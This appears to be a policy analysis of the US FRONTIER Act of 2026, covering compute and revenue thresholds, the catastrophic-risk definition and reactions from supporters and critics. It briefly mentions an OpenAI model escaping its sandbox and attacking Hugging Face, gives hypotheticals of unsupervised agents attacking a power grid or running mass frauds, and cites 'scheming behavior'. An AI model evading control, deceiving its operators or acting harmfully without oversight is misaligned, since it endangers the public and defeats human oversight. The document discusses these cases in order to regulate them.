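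Consumer Federation of America (2026) made a similar complaint. It told Congress not to support or amend the draft, and to pass bills on privacy, AI-generated scams, dangerous chatbots, surveillance pricing and data centres. The Center for Data Innovation was friendlier to the draft, but its *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (2026) also called for transparency about AI's effects beyond "its most dramatic failure modes".

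There was less agreement about the frontier rules. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that aggressive audits could expose trade secrets. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the audits but still wanted the states to lead. Public Citizen's J.B. Branch doubted that the government would have the staff to enforce any of it. The White House was another obstacle, since it had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

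These critics showed little interest in removing the workforce, cybersecurity or research titles. The signatories of the June letter liked parts of them, while Lieu and the Consumer Federation wanted Congress to address more subjects.

### What the July bill kept, changed and dropped

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has nine sections. Its core comes from four of the draft's 46 sections, which cover definitions, transparency duties, IVO assessments and the preemption of state law. The sponsors rewrote all four. The table compares the two texts.

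| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Kept |
| Published safety frameworks and reports on new models | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Enforcement by state attorneys general | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million, with most duties starting above $500 million | No minimum revenue; heavier duties in two tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Changed |
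| Outside checks | A licensed IVO audits and assesses every large developer | Yearly audit for large developers; IVO assessment for very large ones | Changed |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Changed |
| Preemption | State laws specifically regulating model development | New state duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Narrowed |
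| Expiry of frontier duties and preemption | After three years | None | Changed |
| Office in charge | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Replaced |
| Funding for that office | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Registration fees only | Mostly dropped |
| Government orders to suspend or restrict a model | None | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Added |
| Public register of large developers | None | Yes | Added |
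| Publication of each audit report | Not required | Required, with redactions | Added |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Fraud penalties and free-speech study | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Workforce, cybersecurity and research titles | Yes | None | Dropped |

The sponsors made the bill narrower in subject and stricter in several respects. Developers must now report an incident within days instead of weeks, and a new section on emergency orders takes up 17 of the 74 pages. The groups behind the June letter had complained that the draft would not keep a single dangerous product off the market. Emergency orders partly address that complaint, although they apply only to an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is looser for large developers below the top tier, which no longer need an IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate and need only an auditor to check that they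 follow their own frameworks.

Just after the bill was introduced, Daniel Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, compared it with the draft in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (Parshall, 2026). He was pleased that the sponsors had closed a gap he had pointed out in the draft, which left out developers with little revenue, however large their models. He was less happy that the new Under Secretary would be "an at-will appointee with no budget". The Commerce Secretary would fill the post without Senate confirmation and for no fixed term.

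The Under Secretary's office would have 180 days to write rules on the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. It would also receive developers' incident reports, audit reports and unredacted documents. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another analysis of the bill, argues that the Under Secretary would be one of the most important people in the world for frontier AI regulation.

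The draft authorised $300 million for CAISI over three years, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. It also let CAISI charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The FRONTIER Act authorises no funding, and the fees it allows may cover only the cost of registering developers.

CAISI would not disappear, because the Commerce Department created it without a statute and the bill does not abolish it. In June Franklin was already seeking more money for CAISI through the 2027 appropriations process, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The bill never mentions CAISI, so it is unclear whether CAISI's staff would work for the Under Secretary or whether the two offices would both evaluate models.

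The loss of the whistleblower section is more surprising. The draft would have protected any company's employees and contractors who reported a violation of federal AI law. Someone who lost a job for reporting one could have got it back, with twice the lost pay and compensation for legal costs, and no employment contract could have waived these rights. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation of the new rules. They could still report a safety incident through the bill's confidential channel, which is open to any member of the public. But Parshall noted that nothing would stop the company from firing them for it. He thinks the sponsors could restore the old section with a short amendment.

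The FRONTIER Act also dropped several smaller provisions that mattered for frontier safety. The draft's cybersecurity title would have required large frontier developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models, so that the maintainers could find and fix vulnerabilities. It would also have ordered a GAO report on how well companies protect model weights. The Act left out the research title's testing programme with the national laboratories as well.

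In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Trahan's office describes the bill as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", which suggests that the sponsors decided what to cut partly by congressional committee jurisdiction. The draft had CAISI report to the House science committee and sent whistleblower complaints to the Labor Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the GAO's reports on the IVO market go to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Committee jurisdiction would explain why the sponsors dropped the CAISI and whistleblower provisions, even though both are closely connected to frontier safety, but the sponsors give no reason in their announcements.

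Parshall also guesses that the sponsors had included the workforce, cybersecurity and research titles as "horse-trading machinery" to win votes. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office says the bill grew out of the broader Great American AI Act framework, and Subramanyam called it "only the first step". The missing parts may yet return, but the announcement does not name a separate bill for any of them.

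### Who changed position, and why

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the draft in June but endorsed the bill after its introduction, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, a release from Trahan's office. The group had warned that the preemption clause was too broad and would prevent states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation, and had offered to work with the sponsors. The sponsors then limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk matters that the federal law would regulate, and left states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to the release, this answered the group's central concern.

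Trahan's explanation is plausible because the group objected to a specific clause and the sponsors changed it, though she has an obvious interest in presenting her revision as a success. Nicholas Garcia, the group's senior policy counsel, said he supported the bill because frontier AI needs binding rules at every stage of a model's life. Neither explanation involves job training or liquid cooling. The sponsors could have met the objection by rewriting one clause of the 269-page draft and keeping the rest.

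Bullock also changed his mind. He had judged the June draft "net-negative" because of its preemption, but the July bill included the changes he had asked for. In a statement that Trahan's office circulated within a week of its introduction, he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He still saw flaws in it and thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

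Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), who had also had concerns about the draft, welcomed the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions. AVERI still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI raised the same problem and disliked that preemption would now be permanent.

Some of the praise is little help in judging the revision, because it was for features already in the June draft. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, likes the bill because it licenses IVOs to assess developers and does not fix detailed technical standards in law. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, likewise praised a competitive market of verifiers. The July bill kept these features but applies IVO assessments to fewer companies.

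A few supporters did praise the bill for being narrow. Peters said the comment process had worked and called the result "a targeted bill". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked that it focused on a handful of companies and left everyone else alone, and Franklin made much the same point. But they were mostly talking about how few companies the bill covers, not how few subjects. The draft had also reserved its main safety duties for large frontier developers. Peters and Franklin had supported the draft too, so their support didn't depend on shortening it.

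The list of sponsors did not grow either. The same three Republicans and three Democrats who released the draft introduced the bill. TechNet, an association of technology executives, was noncommittal about the much shorter text. It had called the broad June proposal "a constructive starting point", but said of the new bill only that it welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation".

Narrower preemption therefore explains more of the documented change in support than dropping subjects does. It is hard to say how much more, because the sponsors also added emergency orders and shortened the reporting deadline, and some supporters may have cared mainly about those changes. Events outside Congress mattered too. In a statement on the bill, Houchin alluded to the OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox, which was in the news that week. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought recent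 weeks had made federal outside evaluation look especially useful, and Parshall saw "far fewer skeptics" of AI oversight than a week earlier. Some people might have been friendlier to the June draft too if it had come out in late July.

The sponsors could have narrowed the preemption in June without dropping any subjects from the draft. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act says that the Act's preemption matches the functions it regulates, and the draft's frontier sections already regulated nearly the same functions. Dropping the other subjects did arguably weaken the case for broader preemption, because a bill that regulates only catastrophic risk has a weaker claim to displace state laws on anything else.

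The new support also came from a limited group. Most of the people and organisations that Trahan's office quoted specialise in AI policy, and none of the organisations had signed the June letter. Public Knowledge, the most prominent consumer group to change sides, had not signed it either. The July bill narrowed preemption but dropped the workforce provisions that the unions and other signatories had praised. Chip Roy had rejected any federal preemption, and the bill still preempts some state laws. It also covers fewer subjects than the earlier version, although Lieu and the Consumer Federation had asked Congress to add more.

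## Which models and developers are covered

The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that have begun training a model above its compute threshold. A developer's revenue and AI spending then determine how heavy its duties are. A company could spend $20 billion on AI and have no duties under the bill if it never began training such a model. Any company that crosses the threshold has some duties, even if it has never sold anything.

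### Counting the computation

The bill covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model built only to design proteins would probably not be covered, even if training it took a lot of computation and a hostile user could do serious harm with it.

A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because both integer operations (on whole numbers) and floating-point operations (which allow fractions) count, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by changing the number format its chips use.

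The copy of the bill on Lori Trahan's website prints the figure as "10✖26", which means 260, while her office's summary gives the intended 10^26. The House of Representatives text also numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter, so the power to change the compute threshold cites a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. The correct reference is to the twelfth definition, l being the twelfth letter. The sponsors can still correct these errors in committee or in a reintroduced bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

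The usual estimate, six operations per parameter per token of training text, gives a quick answer for most models:

- One trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26. The bill covers this model.
- 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25. The bill does not cover this one.

A developer near the threshold can choose whether to cross it. If the first company stopped at 16.5 trillion tokens, its total would be 9.9 × 10^25, and it would have no duties for the model, which would probably be almost as good.

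Training after the original run also counts, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. The 400-billion-parameter model is 6.4 × 10^25 operations short of the threshold, so further training could make it a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to generate and another six to learn from. The developer would therefore need to train the model on about 20 trillion tokens of its own attempts, which is more than its original training text. The bill does not specify whether generating the attempts counts as training. If only the learning counts, the figure rises to about 27 trillion.

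The rule on later training is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^21, which would cost about $1,400 at two dollars per chip-hour. The bill adds the original run to any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that the start-up has now trained a frontier model, or that only the company that did the original run has. According to CSIS, California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed this by covering a fine-tuned model only if it involved at least 10^25 operations and $10 million. The FRONTIER Act needs a similar minimum if its sponsors want to avoid regulating thousands of small firms that adapt other companies' models.

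It is also somewhat unclear when coverage begins. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one. California's law, in the codified text that Counsel Stack publishes, also mentions the computation a developer "intends to use", so it clearly applies from the first day of a large planned run. The FRONTIER Act omits this phrase and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount of computation. A company halfway through its first large run could therefore argue that it does not have a frontier model yet, although a thief could already steal the weights.

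### The revenue and spending tiers

Every frontier developer must report on new models and critical safety incidents. The bill's main additional duties are a published safety framework with a yearly audit for "large" developers and assessment by an IVO for "very large" ones. Both tiers are based on the previous 36 months, counting the developer and its affiliates together.

| Text | Which models | Money test for the heavier duties |
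|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| June draft | More than 10^26, from a developer with over $50 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
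| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| European Union, heaviest duties | At least 10^25, or any model the AI Office designates | None |

Revenue here means all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. AI spending means money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A developer therefore cannot reduce the figure by booking its computers as a long-term investment.

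Three invented companies show how the tests differ. Alder is a research start-up that relies on its investors' money. Birch sells access to its models. Cedar is the AI laboratory of a large retail group, and its figures include the whole group.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, in operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Revenue over 36 months | $20 million | $900 million | $60 billion |
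| AI spending over 36 months | $1.4 billion | $6 billion | $15 billion |
| Revenue in the last calendar year | $12 million | $450 million | $22 billion |
| Under the FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer only | Large | Very large |
| Under the June draft | Not covered | Frontier developer only | Large |
| Under California's law | Frontier developer only | Frontier developer only | Large |

The July revision matters most for companies like Birch, which spends billions on AI but earns just under the $500 million threshold set by the states and the June draft. As a result, only the FRONTIER Act would make Birch publish a safety framework.

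Alder's treatment is harder to defend. The company has spent more than enough to count as large, but to qualify it must also have revenue above $50 million. The July revision at least brought Alder into the bottom tier. But it could spend $30 billion, keep its best model for its own researchers and stay in that tier as long as its revenue didn't exceed $50 million. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an auditor, but spending of $1 billion already suggests that it can, and revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are.

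The government would recalculate the tiers on the first day of each month. If a new contract took Alder's 36-month revenue past $50 million on 12 March, Alder would move into the large tier on 1 April. It could drop back to a lower tier later, as old revenue and spending left the 36-month window.

Cedar's position depends on the word "affiliate". If the laboratory itself earned only $200 million, then without the parent's revenue it would count as large rather than very large and would not need an IVO. The bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control. Read literally, that could exclude a parent that owns its laboratory directly and include one that owns it through a holding company. The sponsors surely did not intend this, but a company with much to gain from the literal reading might argue for it in court.

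These figures would not matter if Cedar had trained only the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. That model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, too few to make Cedar a frontier developer, even with a $60 billion parent.

### How many models are above the line

Public counts of covered models are small and probably too low. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^26 and the European threshold of 10^25, which therefore covered about eighteen models in total.

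CSIS concluded that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That seems unlikely, because Epoch's list stops in May and leaves out models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Epoch has to estimate computation from outside, often without a figure from the developer, so a model can be missing for lack of a good estimate. Khan's estimate of about five frontier labs is probably closer to the number of developers covered, though it is not a count of companies above a legal threshold.

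In *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods likewise expected the June draft's main duties to apply to only a "relatively small number" of leading developers, but it gave no figure.

The states may provide better numbers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the New York and Illinois laws require large frontier developers to keep filings on their ownership and business with a state agency. The FRONTIER Act's register would serve a similar purpose nationally. But all three cover only large developers, so the government might learn of a company like Alder only when it released a model or reported an incident.

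### Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the Act does not let the Under Secretary lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after it is published.

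The bill's criteria for setting thresholds can conflict with this arrangement. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to best capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, accounting for advances in algorithms and hardware. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the criteria would require a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could not set one.

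The size of the problem depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer can match today's 10^26 model with

10^26 / r^t operations.

After two years, the figure is 2.5 × 10^25 if r = 2 and about 1.1 × 10^25 if r = 3. In the second case, by the first required review, a developer could use a ninth of the computation to match a model that the bill was written to cover.

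Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because it measures the cost of getting answers from a model, which can also fall when chips get cheaper or companies cut prices. The training computation needed to reach a given score may fall much more slowly. Still, Epoch's finding gives no reason to expect a modest rate, and even a modest rate would make the threshold outdated within one or two reviews.

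There is a good argument for being able to raise the compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford training runs of 10^26 operations, and some of the resulting models will be well behind the best. A run that costs $140 million today would cost $35 million if prices halved twice. By then a 10^26 model might be ordinary, and regulating its developer would achieve little.

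The money tiers already deal with much of this, though. A newcomer that trained a $35 million model would have only the lightest duties until it had both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. The bill therefore protects small companies through both the tiers and the power to raise the thresholds. But it has no protection against a dangerous model that took less computation than the bill's drafters expected, and Congress would have to pass another law to add one.

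Other texts are more flexible. The clearest example is the European Union's power to designate smaller models. Under an early version of California's SB 53, the attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but the law would not have covered those developers until the legislature acted. Under the June draft, CAISI would have recommended changes to the key definitions every year from 2028. Anthropic wants an agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

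Those safeguards matter because lowering a threshold, unlike raising one, brings new companies under the law. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day under the transparency and verification rules, and up to $10 million for violating an emergency order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official making this decision would not need Senate confirmation. Congress could still allow reductions but require published evidence, a notice period and a right to go to court.

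### Distilled models, foreign models and computation after training

Distillation is the quickest way for a developer to stay below the compute threshold. The developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the large model has one trillion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Generating 10 trillion tokens with it, at two operations per parameter for each token, takes 2 × 10^25 operations. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 6 × 10^24. Even counting both steps, the small model's total is 2.6 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold.

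The bill counts later changes to an existing model, but the small model is a new one, so the large model's training would probably not count towards it. If a frontier developer made both, it would still have duties for the large model, but its safety framework would not have to cover the small one, because that requirement applies only to frontier models. If another company made the small model, that company might have no duties.

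New York's legislators tried to close this gap. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation. CSIS traces the clause to alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost only $6 million, though the experiments leading up to it apparently cost far more. The final law dropped the clause. CSIS thinks that naming one technique would not have solved the problem, because developers may find other ways to make small models powerful. Michigan's pending bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation if its developer had also spent over $100 million on computation for its models in the previous 12 months. That total could include the hundreds of experiments that precede a cheap final training run.

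The FRONTIER Act in principle covers foreign developers, since it applies to any entity in interstate or foreign commerce, wherever it is headquartered. A Chinese company whose model Americans used could be a frontier developer if it had used more than 10^26 operations in training. None of the three models on the CSIS list is Chinese, and even a very large model could stay under that threshold. A model with two trillion parameters that used only 100 billion of them on each token would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens.

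Even if a foreign company's model exceeded the threshold, an American regulator would have trouble checking how much computation the company had used, or collecting a fine if it had no assets in the United States. If the company had published the model's weights, users would already have their own copies. An American firm that only ran a copy would not be a developer under the bill, because it had not trained the model. These problems would limit the effect of any domestic frontier law on open-weight models from abroad, whatever threshold Congress chose.

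The bill counts the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it, which leaves a different kind of gap. Many models do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, or when several copies work together. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 2 × 10^17 operations to produce a million tokens of reasoning, and a thousand copies doing that perform 2 × 10^20. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do, depending on how much computation their users are willing to pay for.

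### Covering companies or abilities instead

One alternative is to focus regulation more on companies than on individual models. Anthropic's proposal partly does this by pairing a lower compute threshold with a test of AI revenue or AI research spending. If Alder spent $1 billion on AI research in a year, it could not avoid the main duties by selling nothing, because either revenue or spending can satisfy the test.

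A company test also handles distillation better when the same company makes both models, and it suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting weights or appointing someone to be responsible for safety. But it cannot be the only test, because one based only on AI spending would cover a bank that spent $1 billion on fraud detection software. It also misses small developers by design. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. His objection applies even more to the FRONTIER Act's money tiers than to its compute threshold.

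Others worry that the rules would cover too many companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He wrote that its 10^25 threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point if computation is the only test, because 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at the prices used earlier, and a well-funded start-up can already afford that. But the money tests Anthropic published in June would still exempt such a start-up, so his criticism depends on whether the draft bill kept them.

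Safety advocates attacked the same draft for the opposite reason. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because of its rules on evaluators and on blocking models, even though the draft's threshold is ten times lower.

The other alternative is to regulate models by their measured capabilities, as the June executive order does for cyber operations. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less computation. Such a threshold would cover a dangerous distilled model as easily as a large one and exempt a large but harmless model.

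The weakness of using test scores to decide which models are covered is that somebody has to build the tests. Tests for hacking are the furthest along, while loss of control has no accepted measurement. A purely cyber test would miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at virology. Test scores are also harder for a developer to estimate in advance, and easier to dispute, than the total compute used in training.

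The two approaches work better together. A developer can know in advance, from the amount of computation, that it must test a model and protect the weights, and the test results can then determine whether heavier duties apply. For models below the computation threshold, the European power to designate individual models is the most practical addition to a federal bill. An agency could use it fairly easily on open-weight models, which it can download and test without the developer's help. For a closed model from a small company, the agency would first need a reason to investigate, such as a report from an employee, and the FRONTIER Act no longer protects employees who make such reports.

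## Which harms count as catastrophic, and which are left out

Most of a developer's duties under the FRONTIER Act depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what dangers a safety framework must address, what an IVO assesses, and when the Commerce Secretary may suspend a model. The definition leaves out job losses, so a developer's framework would not have to address them even if its model put a million people out of work.

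### The definition, phrase by phrase

In the House of Representatives text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control in that incident. The definition leaves out harms that meet neither threshold in a single incident, and harms that involve none of these actions by the model.

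The definition concerns risk, so nobody has to be hurt before a developer's duties begin. It covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a model can pose a catastrophic risk even if the company never releases it. "Storage" covers the risk that someone steals the weights.

"Foreseeable" limits the definition to dangers that a careful developer could anticipate, and "material" excludes trivial ones. But the bill sets no probability threshold. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 10 million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. A developer that looked only at the probability might call this risk immaterial, while one that multiplied the probability by the number of deaths would not. The bill mentions both probability and magnitude in the standard that IVOs apply, and the sponsors could easily add the same words here.

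The model only has to "materially contribute", so it need not be the main cause. If a group has a 2% chance of building a working weapon on its own and a 6% chance with a model's help, the model has tripled the danger, although the group would probably fail either way. The bill does not specify how large the contribution has to be. The June draft covered harm "as a result of" a model's conduct, which courts often read to mean that the harm would not have happened otherwise. The July wording is probably easier to satisfy when a human attacker does most of the work.

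The bill counts deaths and serious injuries together and requires more than 50, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Exactly 50 victims are not, although the summary from Lori Trahan's office gives the figure as "50+". The bill doesn't combine harm to people with harm to property, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. It also doesn't define serious injury, so a court might have to decide whether severe psychological harm qualifies.

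Property can be intangible, so it probably includes data and trade secrets, but the bill excludes a fall in the value of shares ("the loss of value of equity"). Lost wages and lost sales probably don't count either, because courts usually treat them as economic losses rather than property damage.

### What the model has to do

The federal weapons provision covers help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". California's law, reproduced in the AGORA database's *California SB 53* (2025), requires "expert-level assistance" and does not list cyber weapons. The federal wording could therefore cover fairly basic help that nobody has published.

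Adding cyber weapons also closes a gap in both California's law and the June draft. Suppose a hacker supervises a model through every step of a cyberattack that kills 60 people. The attack involves no biological or nuclear weapon, and the model never evades anyone's control. The older wording arguably doesn't cover the risk of such an attack, but the July bill does if the hacker's tool is a "cyber weapon", a term the bill does not define.

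The bill separately excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". Without that qualification, a developer could claim the exclusion because a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. The weapons provision lacks the qualification, so if someone publishes the weights of a model that gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is now "publicly available" and that its own model no longer poses a risk of this kind. The sponsors could fix this by repeating the qualification or by using California's wording.

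A crime counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes theft by false pretence, which covers most scams. The list leaves out manslaughter. If a model running a hospital's drug pumps miscalculated and killed 60 patients, the accident would fall outside the definition. A person who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, but murder usually requires intent or extreme recklessness, and the model would not have evaded control either. California's law has nearly the same list, even though the findings at its start mention malfunctions as well as malicious uses.

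Harm caused by a model that evades the control of its developer or user can count as catastrophic even if no crime is involved. For example, if a model escaped and accidentally caused an explosion at a chemical plant, the explosion would count if it did enough damage.

Two other exclusions are narrower. The first is for lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer that supplies a model to the armed forces need not treat lawful military use as a catastrophic risk, though a foreign spy's theft of the same model would still count as one. The second is for harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It would apply, for example, if a criminal used a frontier model only to translate a ransom note and separate malware did the damage.

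### Six test cases

The table applies the definition to six invented risks.

| Risk | Covered? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a group make and release a pathogen that kills 400 people | Yes | Help with a biological weapon that is "not publicly available"; more than 50 deaths |
| An unsupervised AI agent attacks the power grid, and 70 people die in the blackout | Yes | A cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight"; more than 50 deaths |
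| Trading models set off a market fall that cuts share values by $2 trillion | No | Property excludes "the loss of value of equity" |
| A model commits 100,000 frauds of $10,001 each | Unclear | "Single incident"; "no meaningful human oversight" |
| Employers use a model to replace two million workers | No | No death, injury or property damage, and no listed conduct |
| A chatbot encourages a child to self-harm | No | "More than 50 people"; no listed conduct |

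The pathogen's victims might die over several months in different countries, but their deaths would all arise from one release. It is harder to tell whether the exclusion for public information applies. It would if the model only repeated a published protocol. More realistically, the group would already have the papers and would use the model to work out why its experiments kept failing. Each fact in the answer might be public, but advice tailored to the group's own mistakes would not be available elsewhere in a similar form, so the definition probably covers this case.

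If nobody dies, the grid attack might not count as catastrophic, even if it shuts down a large part of the economy. For example, it might destroy $200 million of equipment and cost businesses $6 billion in sales. Only the equipment is clearly property, and $200 million is a fifth of the $1 billion threshold. The bill also doesn't specify whose oversight matters. If an attacker's supervision of the agent counts as "meaningful human oversight", then whether the attack is catastrophic depends on the cyber weapon wording instead.

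Even without the exclusion of equity losses, the market case would not count as catastrophic, because trading badly is not a listed crime. The exclusion matters more when a model commits a crime that is on the list. A company's share price can fall by billions after a hack that costs little to repair, so without the exclusion an ordinary breach at a very large company might count as a catastrophe. That is a good reason for the exclusion, which neither California's law nor the June draft contains. Theft is different, because if an agent stole $1.2 billion of shares from customers' accounts, the customers would lose the shares themselves and not just some of their value.

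The 100,000 frauds total $1,000,100,000, just over the $1 billion threshold. At $10,000 each, they would total exactly $1 billion and fall short. If thousands of criminals used the model separately, each directing it against a few victims, the definition would exclude the frauds because there would be many incidents and plenty of human oversight. But one agent might run the whole scheme over a weekend after a single instruction. The bill does not settle whether that would be one operation, as a prosecutor could argue, or 100,000 thefts, as the developer could.

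Mass layoffs do not count as catastrophic harm, for three reasons. Wages are not property in the usual sense, replacing workers is not a listed crime, and managers, rather than AI models, decide whom to dismiss. Addressing only one of these would not be enough to include layoffs.

The chatbot case would not change much if 60 children were harmed over a year, because their conversations would be separate incidents and bad advice to a child is not normally murder or assault. In June Brendan Steinhauser told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states already did far more on child safety than the draft would. Under the July bill the federal government would still do nothing new about such a chatbot, but states could keep their own rules and add new ones.

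### Narrower and wider lists

Senate negotiators considered a shorter list last autumn. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune. Cruz described the aim in a post as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

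Taken literally, that would leave only the pathogen from the six test cases. Biological and nuclear weapons are a sensible minimum, because they can do irreversible damage and almost no one objects to including them. But a bill limited to them would omit cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers with the most public evidence, including the case of the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face.

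Cruz's post may not describe the draft, which the senators had not published, and Klobuchar spoke more generally of "the risks posed by AI systems". According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators wanted a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill's wording would therefore matter a great deal, because a narrow definition would limit what companies had to prevent as well as what they had to write about. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

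Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers a much wider range of harms. Its term "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior" (a model's attempts to deceive the people running it). It also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Both senators named labour and civil liberties among their reasons for the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

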